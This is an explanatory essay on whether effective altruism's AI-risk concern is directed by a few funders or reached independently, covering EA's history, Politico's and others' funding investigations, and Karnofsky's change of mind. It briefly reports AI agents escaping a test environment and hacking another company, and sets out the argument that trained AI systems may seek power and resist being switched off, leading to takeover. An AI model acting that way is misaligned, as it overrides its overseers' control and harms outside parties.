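# Central direction and independent thought in effective altruism's AI safety community

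## Effective altruism, AI risk and what "centrally directed" can mean

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose participants use evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good with their money and careers. It took shape between 2007 and 2011 among charity evaluators and Oxford philosophers. Its three main causes today are global poverty, the suffering of farmed animals, and catastrophes that could strike all of humanity. Among the possible sources of such catastrophes, advanced artificial intelligence (AI) now gets the most attention, and that attention has made the movement a political target. The wider AI safety community consists of researchers, policy workers, funders and campaigners who try to reduce catastrophic risk from AI. Many of them, but not all, have ties to EA.

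Some critics say that a few funders and organisations direct the community's concern about AI risk by deciding what others will say or work on, and that the others comply. Many members reply that they read the arguments and were persuaded. A third view is that a few people and donors shape what many others believe, though nobody gives orders. The dispute is about how the belief spread and how people hold it, and one can study this without first deciding whether the belief is true.

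### Charity evaluators and Oxford philosophers

Effective altruism builds on a moral argument that the Australian philosopher Peter Singer made in 1972. Most people would wade into a shallow pond to save a drowning child, even if it ruined a good suit. Singer argued that distance makes no moral difference, so they should also give up luxuries to save children who are dying of poverty far away. His argument left open which charities people should give to. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, who worked in finance, looked for charities that could show results and found that good data often did not exist. By GiveWell's account, they left their jobs, raised $300,000 from former coworkers and founded GiveWell to do the research full time.

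Something similar was under way in Oxford, where Singer recalls talking to the small group of students who started the movement (*La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, 2026). According to *History of effective altruism* on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, one of the founders, the philosopher Toby Ord, was moved by calculating how much good he could do. About £24 could cure one person of blindness. If he kept living like a student while earning a professor's salary, he could donate roughly £1 million over his life, enough for some 42,000 cures. William MacAskill, another philosopher, said when introducing a talk by Ord that the two had met by chance in 2009. That November they and Bernadette Young launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10 percent of their income to effective charities. In its first year, 64 people joined and pledged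 a total of $21 million.

In 2011 MacAskill and Ben Todd started 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good. Both projects wanted to hire staff, so their founders planned one umbrella charity, and 17 people voted on its name, choosing the Centre for Effective Altruism. Nobody meant the charity to have a public presence, but the name caught on, and GiveWell's *Effective altruism* (2013) described a "nascent" movement to which GiveWell was proud to belong.

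Effective altruism has no formal membership. *Effective altruism in depth*, the movement's own introduction, counts anyone who applies its principles as a participant, whatever they give and whichever cause they choose. Estimates of its size therefore depend on who is counting. The EA Forum's history cites a 2019 estimate of 2,315 highly engaged people and between 4,700 and 10,000 in the community overall, while the introduction gives a figure of tens of thousands in more than 70 countries. Survey respondents are quite similar to each other. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, cite a 2024 survey in which about 70 percent leaned left, 69 percent were men, 75 percent were white and the average age was 32. People this similar may well reach similar conclusions without central direction, which is one reason to be careful about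 treating their agreement as evidence of it.

EA has no leader or spokesperson either. AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) describes the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the main conferences, as supporting the movement without directing it. Its head, Zachary Robinson, told AFP that AI safety currently gets the most emphasis but that it would be false to say EA is AI safety. This rules out formal command over participants, but doesn't show how much influence the Centre has through its conferences and courses, 80,000 Hours has through its career advice, or the funders have.

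The most important funder here is Coefficient Giving. In 2011 Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, were setting up their foundation, Good Ventures, and asked GiveWell for guidance. Coefficient Giving's *Our History* traces the organisation back to the resulting collaboration, GiveWell Labs. It became the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014, separated from GiveWell in June 2017, and took its present name in November 2025. *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) says that for most of those years it worked primarily as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures", which means it mostly spent one couple's fortune, though it has since taken on other donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has links to Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is a smaller source of money for work on the long-term future.

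### How AI risk came in

The worry about AI is older than EA and came largely from a neighbouring community, the self-described rationalists, who gathered online around the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong during the 2000s. They wanted to reason more clearly, using explicit probabilities. Their central writer, Eliezer Yudkowsky, has warned since the 2000s that superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, could wipe out humanity. According to an AFP explainer carried by The Standard in October 2026, EA and rationalism overlap heavily in membership and ideas. The two communities were already mixing in 2013, when staff from GiveWell, Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours spent seven days at an "EA Summit" near San Francisco with staff from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded to work on AI risk.

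Academic philosophy also led people in effective altruism to AI risk. Nick Bostrom argued in 2003 that the future could hold so many lives that even a delay in reaching it would prevent an astronomical number of them. By the same reasoning, extinction would prevent far more. In his 2013 doctoral thesis, Nick Beckstead argued for putting the far future first, a position that its supporters now call longtermism. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* became a bestseller, and the EA Forum's history credits it with turning many EAs towards AI safety.

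The first survey of the movement dates from the same year. Respondents could name several causes, and 71 percent supported work on global poverty, while 54 percent supported at least one of "far future", "AI risk" and "x-risk" (short for existential risk). The large grants came later. Open Philanthropy published its first report on AI risk in 2015, and in 2016 Karnofsky, who had earlier doubted the case, put the chance of "transformative" AI by 2036 above 10 percent. Coefficient Giving (2025) now says that it "jumpstarted" the field of AI safety from 2015. One early large grant was $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, according to Scribner (2026) in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*.

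Open Philanthropy's grants cannot have created this interest, because half of the surveyed members already had it, but the grants may have greatly increased it. Rich men were also involved before the grants. Tallinn and the investor Peter Thiel both gave keynote speeches at the 2013 summit. By 2019, 22 percent of surveyed EAs said they had switched their priority to the long-term future or existential risk since joining. We can't tell from this figure whether they switched because of an argument, a friend or a job.

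Sam Bankman-Fried then brought a second fortune to EA. He said he had gone into finance to make money to give away, and his FTX Foundation became a significant source of grants. His cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, went bankrupt in November 2022, and in 2024 a court sentenced him to 25 years in prison for fraud. EA lost him as a donor, along with much of its reputation, and its remaining funders became more important.

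EA drew political attention in 2026. In July OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and hacked another company. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, an AI company with many personal links to EA, warning that AI could kill everyone. Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, and Trump administration officials began to attack EA by name.

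### The argument itself

People who take the risk seriously reason roughly as follows. Leading AI companies are trying to build systems that equal or exceed people at every task, and *Effective altruism in depth* judges it more likely than not that someone will succeed this century. Developers train such systems rather than writing out their goals line by line, so a system may end up with aims that nobody intended. Whatever its aims, it could usually pursue them better if it had more resources and nobody could switch it off, which gives it a reason to seek power over people. If it also surpassed people at science, planning and persuasion, they might be unable to regain control. Companies in a race have little time to check for these problems. Open Philanthropy's 2024 compilation *Key writings on AI development* includes an essay by Ajeya Cotra, then on its staff, who argues that an AI takeover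 is more likely than not if companies race ahead by the most straightforward route. The worst outcomes are human extinction and a permanent loss of human control over the future, and people in the field call the possibility of either an existential risk. Longtermists also count the loss of all later generations, but someone who cares only about people now alive can accept every step of the argument.

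### Four things people mean by "coordinated"

Critics often say that this concern is "coordinated". The word can stand for any of four claims:

1. People at the centre give instructions, and others follow them.
2. Funders' money shapes what people say.
3. Many people believe in the risk because a few respected thinkers do.
4. Allies who already agree plan their publicity together.

*How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, an October 2026 article in The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, is a good example of the mixture. It alleges a "premeditated effort" and cites former jobs, political donations, accounts on the EA Forum, donor lists and the closeness of certain dates. Even if every detail is accurate, former jobs show only that people probably knew each other, donor lists show who paid whom, and dates show the order of events. It would take further evidence to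 show that anyone gave instructions or paid for a change of mind.

Instructions would leave traces, such as talking points passed from one organisation to another, people losing grants and invitations after departing from the expected position, or public positions shifting together with no new argument or event to explain it. To count as central direction, the instructions would have to cross organisational boundaries, because every employer tells its own staff what to work on. Denials don't help much. Open Philanthropy's compilation states that it has no "institutional view" on AI and that its staff and grantees often disagree, but a funder that did give orders might publish the same sentence. Better evidence of independence would be grantees who publicly contradicted the funder on something it cared about and kept their grants.

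Money can shape what the public hears in two ways. First, a researcher who needs a grant may shade her conclusions towards what the funder wants, or stop asking questions it won't pay for. If this is happening, opinions should shift after grants arrive, and again when the funder changes its mind. The second is a selection effect, in which a group looks uniform because people who agree came in and people who disagree went elsewhere. If half of a hundred young researchers are worried about AI and a funder pays only that half, the professionals in the field could be nearly unanimous five years later, even though all of them are sincere and none has changed their mind. To tell the two effects apart, one needs to know what people thought before they were funded and what similar people without funding think.

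Deference means holding a belief because someone else holds it, without having checked the reasons oneself. Its opposite, an independent impression, is what a person would conclude from the arguments alone. If deference explains the concern about AI risk, members' estimates should cluster around those of a few named thinkers and move when those thinkers change their minds, and many members should struggle to reconstruct the argument or answer an obvious objection. This could happen without any grants or orders, but it would make the number of believers weaker evidence that the belief is true. Suppose that 101 people each have a 60 percent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly. If they judge independently, the majority will be right about 98 percent of the time. If 100 of them copy the remaining one, the group is just as large, but the majority will be right only 60 percent of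 the time.

Joint publicity is the easiest of the four to establish and the least surprising. Its signs include a shared timetable, common wording, an open letter with an organiser behind it, or paid staff. Campaigners for almost any cause do these things, and they mostly recruit people who already agree. Joint publicity becomes deceptive when sponsors pass the campaign off as spontaneous, which is called astroturfing. A sceptic quoted in Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign* makes that charge against a group that pays its organisers $2,000 a week. A burst of statements is poor evidence of coordination by itself, because a shock that everybody sees at once also produces one. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* (2026), interprets the rush of attention in autumn 2026 this way, as people saying aloud what they had kept to themselves once others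 went first. He is worried about AI risk and has an interest in that interpretation, much as The Stanford Review has an interest in finding coordination.

Any of the four claims could hold without the rest, and none of them settles whether the risk is real. The Economist complains, in a leader that ran in Hindustan Times as *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, that critics of AI doomerism find it easier "to play the nerd than the ball". EA's older work is a less heated example of the same point. More than 150,000 donors have used GiveWell's research, and few of them can have repeated its analysis of malaria nets. The rest deferred to a small organisation with a few large backers, and the nets still prevent malaria. The origin of a belief does matter when other people treat it as evidence. Someone who worries about AI because so many clever people seem to worry has good reason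 to ask how many of them worked it out for themselves.

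## The case that a few funders and organisations direct the concern

No accuser sets out the whole charge as a single argument, but its parts recur so often that one can assemble it. In something close to the accusers' own terms, it goes like this:

1. Most of the money for work on existential risk from AI comes from one fortune, that of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and it pays for research groups, policy fellows and journalists.
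2. The same people move between the funder, the organisations that live on its grants, the AI companies and the government.
3. Their output agrees. Advanced AI could kill everyone, they say, and governments should restrict who may build it.
4. The public often can't see who paid for what it reads and watches.
5. Therefore the concern is manufactured at the top, and people who think they came to it on their own are mistaken.

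Reporters can check the first four claims, and much of what they have found supports them. The conclusion is also worth taking seriously. If an oil company funded ten think tanks, few people would treat them as ten independent sources on climate change, and critics of EA ask for the same suspicion here. But these critics want very different things, and their aims shape the details of the charge.

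### Gebru and Torres on a shared ideology

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the harms of existing AI systems, made an early and prominent version of this case. She co-led Google's ethical AI team until 2020, when she refused to take her name off a paper about bias in language models. According to TIME, she says Google then fired her, while Google says she resigned. She later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and in a 2022 essay for Wired she accused effective altruism of promoting a dangerous brand of AI safety.

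In 2024 Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres published a longer argument about what they call TESCREAL, an acronym for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. These overlapping movements have high hopes for how technology could transform humanity. According to DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, the two wanted to understand how artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever people can, became a dominant goal in the field. They argue that much of the motivation grew out of the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century. In their view, the eugenicists' prejudices survive among people who build AGI, the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and centralise power, and talk of "safety" helps the builders evade accountability. They want researchers to work instead on defined tasks, since it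 is possible to write safety protocols for those.

The acronym is partly a claim that the same people are involved in several of the seven movements it names. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a public conversation between the two people who coined it, Torres explained that the same names kept turning up. Nick Bostrom had close ties to both rationalists and effective altruists and helped to found longtermism, and for years his institute shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Spelling out such links for one person after another became unmanageable, so they created a single word for all seven movements.

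This version needs a director least, since the shared outlook would be enough to explain why these people say similar things. It also puts people who build AGI and people who want to stop them into one movement. One can defend that grouping because both groups think AGI matters more than almost anything else, but this shared belief does little to show that anyone is instructing them.

### Politico's investigation

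The fullest reporting is Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, published in October 2023. It covers the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places technology fellows in government offices and think tanks and pays their salaries. Politico reported that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had "effectively created" Horizon in 2022 and set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows. Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, had three lieutenants on AI legislation, each with a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Other fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently proposed requiring companies to get a licence to develop advanced AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

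American law lets nonprofits pay for such fellows, and other groups do it too. The ethics specialists Politico consulted worried about whose interests the fellows might serve. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's work on AI policy, sat on Anthropic's board. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and used to be a roommate of her brother Dario, Anthropic's chief executive. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight called the fellowship arrangement a conflict of interest. David Skaggs, a former congressman who long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, asked readers to imagine the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC using a seemingly independent foundation to put foreign policy experts in congressional offices.

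Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the fellowship does not pursue particular policy goals. He said that Horizon does not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risk or direct fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, added that the funder had played no active part in screening, training or placing fellows, even early on, when Horizon's founders worked as consultants to Open Philanthropy. Levine would not say how much Open Philanthropy had spent on fellows since the first grant, and Zwetsloot did not answer when asked what share of Horizon's current funding came from Open Philanthropy.

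Politico also found a document that appears to conflict with the denial about screening. In August 2022 Open Philanthropy wrote that the fellowship would consider candidates who "share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks" and in technology's long-term impacts. The same text praised ideological diversity and said that candidates need not hold any particular worldview. By the time Politico looked, Horizon's own page no longer carried this language. A fellow could be interested in catastrophic risks and still conclude that they are small. But the wording might well have discouraged people without that interest from applying, so the fellowship could have ended up with like-minded fellows even without screening.

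The critics mainly complained that the focus on extinction would crowd out other concerns about AI. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, said it would steer lawmakers away from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who had co-written the White House's blueprint for an AI bill of rights, thought Congress would attend to AI only briefly and couldn't recover time spent on the wrong risk. In a second report, Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, more than half a dozen sceptical researchers said that staffers funded by EA money were skewing how policymakers discuss the subject. These complaints are a serious objection to letting one donor supply so much of a legislature's expertise. But they could all be true even if the fellows sincerely believe what they say, so they don't show that the donor gave the fellows their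 opinions.

### From half a billion dollars to a White House memo

The version of this case that reached the Trump administration owes a lot to Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies technology and its media coverage. In December 2023 she put EA's spending on existential risk from AI at half a billion dollars. She later raised the figure above $1 billion in a post on X, because the earlier data had left out $665 million belonging to the Future of Life Institute, a separate organisation that campaigns on AI risk. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that Weiss-Blatt traces much of the money to Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, Sam Bankman-Fried and Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency Ethereum, with Moskovitz's organisation "by far" the largest donor. The higher total makes the network look richer, but also less controlled by one couple. AlgorithmWatch, a civil-society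 group critical of the focus on superintelligence, also points to safety grants from OpenAI and to a British project backed by governments.

Weiss-Blatt concludes that this is "a top down" movement with no grassroots. In Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch*, she adds that EA attracted recruits by promoting evidence-based charities for the global poor, then steered them towards AI. Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism told AFP that global health has for many years received much more money than AI, which would make it less likely that global health was just a recruiting tool. Newcomers may still have been surprised by the attention to AI, but we couldn't tell from their surprise whether they were later persuaded or pressured.

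David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, took up her research in November 2025. He blamed what he calls the "Doomer Industrial Complex" for Americans' distrust of AI. As evidence he cited polling in which 83 percent of respondents in China, but only 39 percent in the United States, thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms, and he attributed the difference to "propaganda money". The comparison can't support that claim, because China and the United States also differ in their press, their politics and much else that affects what people tell a pollster. Sacks would need to show that American opinion worsened after donors spent the money, and that it worsened most among people the campaigns had reached. Open Philanthropy replied that it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on risks that leaders of both parties recognise.

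Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about EA, offered Roytburg a better reply. He said most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the fears the billionaires talk about. His point is now a little out of date. Nolan and Forlini cite a 2026 Politico poll in which 63 percent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. By the time Nolan and Forlini wrote, though, the public had also heard about AI agents hacking a company, and the administration had spent days attacking EA by name.

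The accusation about journalism also dates from November 2025, when the Washington Examiner published *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. The article examined the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which places reporters at Bloomberg, TIME, the Guardian, NBC News and elsewhere and pays their salaries. Tarbell's donors include Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The Dossier, a right-wing newsletter, later used the phrase "AI Fear Factory" in the headline of *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*. Tarbell says the journalists it funds are impartial. A fair test would compare the fellows' stories with those of colleagues who cover AI for the same outlets on ordinary salaries. If the two groups covered AI in the same way, Tarbell's money would have increased the amount of coverage without biasing it.

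Humans First, a campaign aimed at Trump's supporters, is probably the best example of hidden sponsorship. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reported that it grew out of a Center for AI Safety project, with early money from Open Philanthropy. Many of the conservatives it hoped to reach would have wanted to know that. Other campaigners buy attention openly. ControlAI sponsored an episode of the science channel SciShow that drew 1.8 million views, and its founder, Andrea Miotti, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that he wanted to close a "massive awareness gap" among the public.

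In September 2026, leading AI executives called for slower development, and the US government began making the charge itself. The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, over a picture of Trump saluting. Singer at first took the picture for satire. Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian", according to Scribner. Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign*, reported that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy. In a post that Yáñez-Richards quotes, Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the defence contractor Palantir, compared AI safety to Marxism-Leninism and wrote that both end with an enlightened few restricting everyone else for their own good.

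The following week a memo began to circulate in the White House. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO as face of AI* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) identifies its author only as a Trump political adviser who does not work at the White House. The adviser wrote that EA "built the AI-doom pipeline", named Dario and Daniela Amodei among the people who built the network, and called their family and professional ties "The Anthropic knot". Both Amodeis say they are not effective altruists. The adviser also brought up veganism, abortion and civil rights for digital minds, and complained that EA puts "shrimp over families". These details may make the movement look strange to a conservative reader, but they are not evidence that anyone directs it.

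### For the AI companies or against them

These accusers describe much the same people but disagree about their aims. Raji feared in 2023 that licensing would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic, because few other companies could afford to comply. Gebru and Torres think talk of safety shields the companies from scrutiny. The New Republic, writing after the Pentagon's post, describes EA as a moral permission structure that lets the very rich present the pursuit of wealth as a step towards a better future. In all these accounts, the movement is useful to the technology industry. Trump's officials say nearly the opposite, that it would cripple American AI and let China win. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused it of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to "strong arm" the military.

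In its account of September 2026, the Dossier argues that Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman want both a cartel in which the cost of compliance freezes out smaller rivals and "unilateral disarmament" in the face of China. Vice President JD Vance likewise wondered whether companies that beg for regulation were offering a "Trojan horse". The Dossier's two claims can both be true, since a company may gain from a rule that slows it down if the rule slows its competitors more. Levine had tried to answer the charge about smaller rivals in 2023 by saying that rules for the most advanced models would burden the companies with the most resources and leave start-ups alone, which many experts dispute.

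People with ties to Anthropic disagreed about licensing, however. In June 2023 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, publicly opposed it because it "looks like picking winners". The same year Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, a large think tank, recommended licensing to a congressional committee. RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that spring, and in September Matheny became a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. If anyone were setting positions centrally, Clark and Matheny should have taken the same one on what was then the biggest question in AI policy.

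In August, Pirate Wires (2026), a technology publication hostile to EA, wrote about the more than 1,200 OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had signed a statement urging the White House to slow their companies down. They signed shortly before stock market listings that could release over $100 billion for philanthropy. Pirate Wires expects much of that money to go to effective altruism. If it does, EA will have many more rich donors, and the first premise, that one fortune pays for most of the work, will need revising.

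The accusers' disagreement over motives doesn't clear anybody, because one of them could be right. It also makes the facts they agree on more credible. When a left-leaning magazine, a MAGA newsletter and Politico all trace money to Moskovitz, one can be fairly confident that it came from him. The problem is how they infer the money's purpose. Most of them ask who would gain from the movement's success, and because almost any rule about AI would benefit someone, they tend to find whomever they already distrusted.

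### From a network to instructions

In Politico's 2023 investigation, Raji compares EA's network with the looser alliance of civil rights groups on her own side: "They're so organized, they're so homogenous in their ideology." And so, she adds, "they're much more coordinated". But coordination doesn't follow from shared ideology, because people who already agree have less need to coordinate. Adelstein makes the related point that the hundreds of separate entities on Weiss-Blatt's map of the field use similar language but don't necessarily share a plan.

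To show that the network is centrally directed, an accuser would need more specific evidence, such as a grant agreement that made payment depend on a conclusion, a message from a programme officer telling a think tank what to recommend, guidance to Tarbell's fellows on how to frame a story, or testimony from a former Horizon fellow that the funder told them which clause to put into a bill. None of the accusers discussed here has produced such evidence.

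The closest candidate for evidence of such direction is an email that Politico obtained. The RAND researcher Jeff Alstott sent it on April 19, 2023, the same month that Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million to study risks from advanced AI. The email contained a detailed licensing proposal and went to several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations that eBay's founder set up. Alstott said he had shared the proposal with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties, and he asked the recipients to keep the document and his name "off the public internet". RAND confirmed the email, and its spokesman said that Alstott wanted discretion because the draft was unfinished and that RAND's guidelines stop funders from influencing its analysis.

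In this email, Alstott promotes his own proposal to staffers and to another donor's network. People who dislike quiet lobbying have good reason to object to that, but it doesn't show Open Philanthropy telling him what to propose. The timing of the funding proves little, since a funder that wants work on AI risk will naturally give money to people who are already doing it. The case that funders direct the concern would be much stronger if Alstott had begun to support licensing only once he expected the money.

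The lack of a document is quite strong evidence against a plan that runs through the whole field, but hardly any evidence against private requests to a few directors. Suppose that each organisation that received instructions had a 2 percent chance of revealing them, independently of the others. If 200 organisations had received instructions, the chance that all of them kept the secret would be about 2 percent. With ten organisations, it would be 82 percent.

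The White House memo suggests what better evidence might look like, because reporters obtained a text in which one person supplied a line of attack that others could use. But the Pentagon posted its similar slogan about a week before the memo began to circulate, so it can't have taken the slogan from the memo. Anyone who had the two texts without their dates might easily have thought that it had, and people who compare EA's open letters and op-eds could make the same mistake.

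At least one insider has complained that Open Philanthropy gives less and less money to grantees who fail to take its hints. The funder's staff answer that they turn down the vast majority of opportunities, for many reasons, and that nobody can tell from a refusal which reason applied. If the insider is right, grantees learn what to avoid without written instructions, so a search for such instructions would find none.

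## The case that people were persuaded one by one

Defenders of EA accept most of the facts about money and friendships but say that persuasion came first. In their account, a few people without much money made an argument, others examined it and came to agree, and some of those others were rich or went on to run foundations. People who agree on something they consider that important then tend to work together, share houses and sometimes marry. If this is right, persuasion produced most of the ties that the accusers map. There should also be people who resisted the argument, explained why in public, and later changed their minds for reasons they could state. Holden Karnofsky, who ran the main funder, is the best-documented example.

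### What MacAskill thinks is centralised

In *Decision-making and decentralisation in EA*, MacAskill (2023), one of the movement's founders, distinguishes three reasons why people do what somebody else wants: they fear punishment, such as losing pay (authority), they trust the other person's judgement (deference), or the other person has convinced them (persuasion). He says he very rarely sees anyone in EA follow an order without broadly understanding and endorsing the reasons for it, but he finds deference fairly common when people choose an area to work on. He therefore rejects the charge of central direction without claiming that everybody worked things out alone.

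Funding is the most centralised part of EA that MacAskill describes. In 2023 Open Philanthropy supplied about 70 percent of the funding for building the EA movement, and anyone planning a movement-building project at $1 million a year or more probably needed its support. Effective Ventures, a pair of charities, housed most of the work, including the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours. The 17 "senior figures" MacAskill names, including himself, had all held a position at Open Philanthropy or a senior one at Effective Ventures. About 30 senior people usually met once a year. People planning a major project normally asked others for their views first, and the culture discouraged going ahead if most others thought the project harmful.

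Nobody holds a trademark on "effective altruism", so anyone can use the name, and nobody can expel a participant. Organisers can refuse someone a grant, a conference place or an account on the EA Forum, but that person can carry on and call the work EA. Refusing a grant may still be an effective sanction against someone whose salary depends on it. MacAskill places EA near Protestantism, Buddhism and most social movements on a scale of centralisation that runs from North Korea to the American start-up scene.

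He thinks this leaves EA in "the worst of both worlds". Outsiders treat it as a single body and attribute any participant's actions to the movement, yet it lacks the clear decisions and tight coordination that a central body could provide. Insiders make a similar mistake when they notice that nobody is doing something useful and assume that better-informed people have a reason not to do it. They then leave it undone too, although often nobody has tried it.

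MacAskill mostly recommended further decentralisation. He wanted more large donors, and a scheme for big donors to give money to other people to distribute. He expected about half of the projects inside Effective Ventures to become independent, and suggested the Centre and the Forum might change their names. He also planned to leave the board of Effective Ventures UK and stop giving opening and closing talks at conferences for a while, so that people would stop seeing him as the face of EA. He wanted to centralise only some services, such as a guide to who does what and a team that watches for risks to the movement. He wanted EA to resemble an academic field such as analytic philosophy, where people share methods and questions but disagree enormously about the answers.

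MacAskill had reasons to play down central control. He was writing after the collapse of FTX, and he worried that readers would think he was disowning responsibility. But he concedes the accusers' most important point, about who provides the money. He also reports that Open Philanthropy funded competitors to the movement's central organisations. When Emma Abele and James Aung thought the Centre was serving some student groups badly, they set up the Global Challenges Project with Open Philanthropy's money. Open Philanthropy also supported Probably Good, a rival to 80,000 Hours. This is decent evidence that the funder doesn't punish criticism of its allies' methods. It is weaker evidence about what happens to people who think the worry about AI is mistaken, since neither rival arose from that disagreement.

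His remark that EA was notably less centralised before about 2015 may help the defenders more. The 2014 survey showed that the concern was already widespread by then, so central control is a poor explanation of how it began.

### How Karnofsky changed his mind

Karnofsky first heard the argument in 2007, the year he co-founded GiveWell, from people who admired Eliezer Yudkowsky and his Singularity Institute, now called MIRI. He described his reaction nine years later in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. The topic fascinated him, and he accepted that a very powerful AI need not share human values. But hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed the Institute's views, and he guessed that the experts had strong counterarguments they weren't bothering to state.

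By June 2010, Karnofsky was writing that AI carried enormous risks and benefits and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the discussion (GiveWell, 2010). He still didn't think the Institute was a good use of a donor's money. The next year he debated this with Jaan Tallinn, who supported the Institute, and GiveWell (2011) published the transcript. Tallinn hoped for research on "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut down an AI if it behaved abnormally. He admitted that it was hard to assess their value so long before they might be needed, which Karnofsky said was "exactly my issue".

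In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Karnofsky explained at length why GiveWell would not recommend the Institute, which wanted to work out goals that would keep a superhuman AI "Friendly" to people. He put the chance that switching on an AI built with such goals would be catastrophic above 90 percent, even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the design, because a small error could be fatal and nobody could experiment first. He also thought it more than 90 percent likely that the distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would not matter, for instance because more ordinary software would first change the world beyond recognition.

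His other main objection was that the Institute ignored the difference between tools and agents. Karnofsky called a program a tool if it works out which action would best achieve a goal and shows a person the answer, and an agent if it carries out the action itself. Google Maps is a tool because it displays the best route and lets the user decide whether to take it. He wrote that practically all existing software could run as a tool and that tools were much safer, yet the Institute seemed to assume that advanced AI would be an agent.

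He also thought poorly of the organisation because it had few impressive endorsements, was too selective about whose feedback it took seriously, and had lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, more than a fifth of that year's budget. He told donors that withholding money would probably do more for its mission than giving. Luke Muehlhauser, then the Institute's executive director, read a draft and generally agreed that the complaints were either correct or wrong but without a clear written answer. Muehlhauser later ran Open Philanthropy's work on AI policy.

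Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013 and began to meet people who worked on AI. He gathered that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the Institute's worries but had no particular reasons for dismissing them. In January 2014 his team began a brief investigation, and by June he suspected that the field was neglecting a real problem. Then Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. Karnofsky had skimmed the book beforehand, thought its message very similar to the Institute's, and would have strongly predicted that AI researchers would ignore or pan it. Instead it received a good deal of favourable attention, and Stuart Russell, a mainstream AI researcher, agreed that aligning AI systems with human values was a problem. The criticisms that Karnofsky read did not convince him, and he saw no AI researcher use his own argument about tools. After reports from the Future of Life Institute's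 conference in Puerto Rico, he decided that there were no hidden counterarguments.

He also had technical reasons. Researchers were growing excited about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a reward. The technique seemed likely to make agents easier to build than tools. He had also been counting on people being able to inspect a system's reasoning, but this was hard to do with systems produced by reinforcement learning or by deep learning, the training of large neural networks.

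### What his change of mind shows

A wish for grants can't explain this conversion, because Karnofsky was helping to give money away while the Institute was looking for donors. In this case, the community persuaded the funder with the largest fortune. Karnofsky had also published his objections years earlier and invited people to answer them. That makes it harder to suspect that he invented his earlier doubts, though the explanation of why they faded is still his own recollection. He had expected closer study to bring him nearer to conventional opinion, but it took him further away.

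His views changed less than they might seem to have, though. In 2012 he already considered existential risk a promising cause and thought that a superhuman agent would very likely be catastrophic. Much of what changed afterwards was how he interpreted the experts' silence. If they had never thought about the problem, their silence was no longer a reason to dismiss it, but it wasn't a reason to believe in it either. For that he needed the argument itself, and he came to rely more on other people in judging it, so what had been persuasion became partly deference, in MacAskill's terms. He wrote that as his opinion of EA improved, he became more inclined to believe that its arguments had careful thinking behind them. He added that in future he would give more weight to ideas that the relevant people in EA took seriously.

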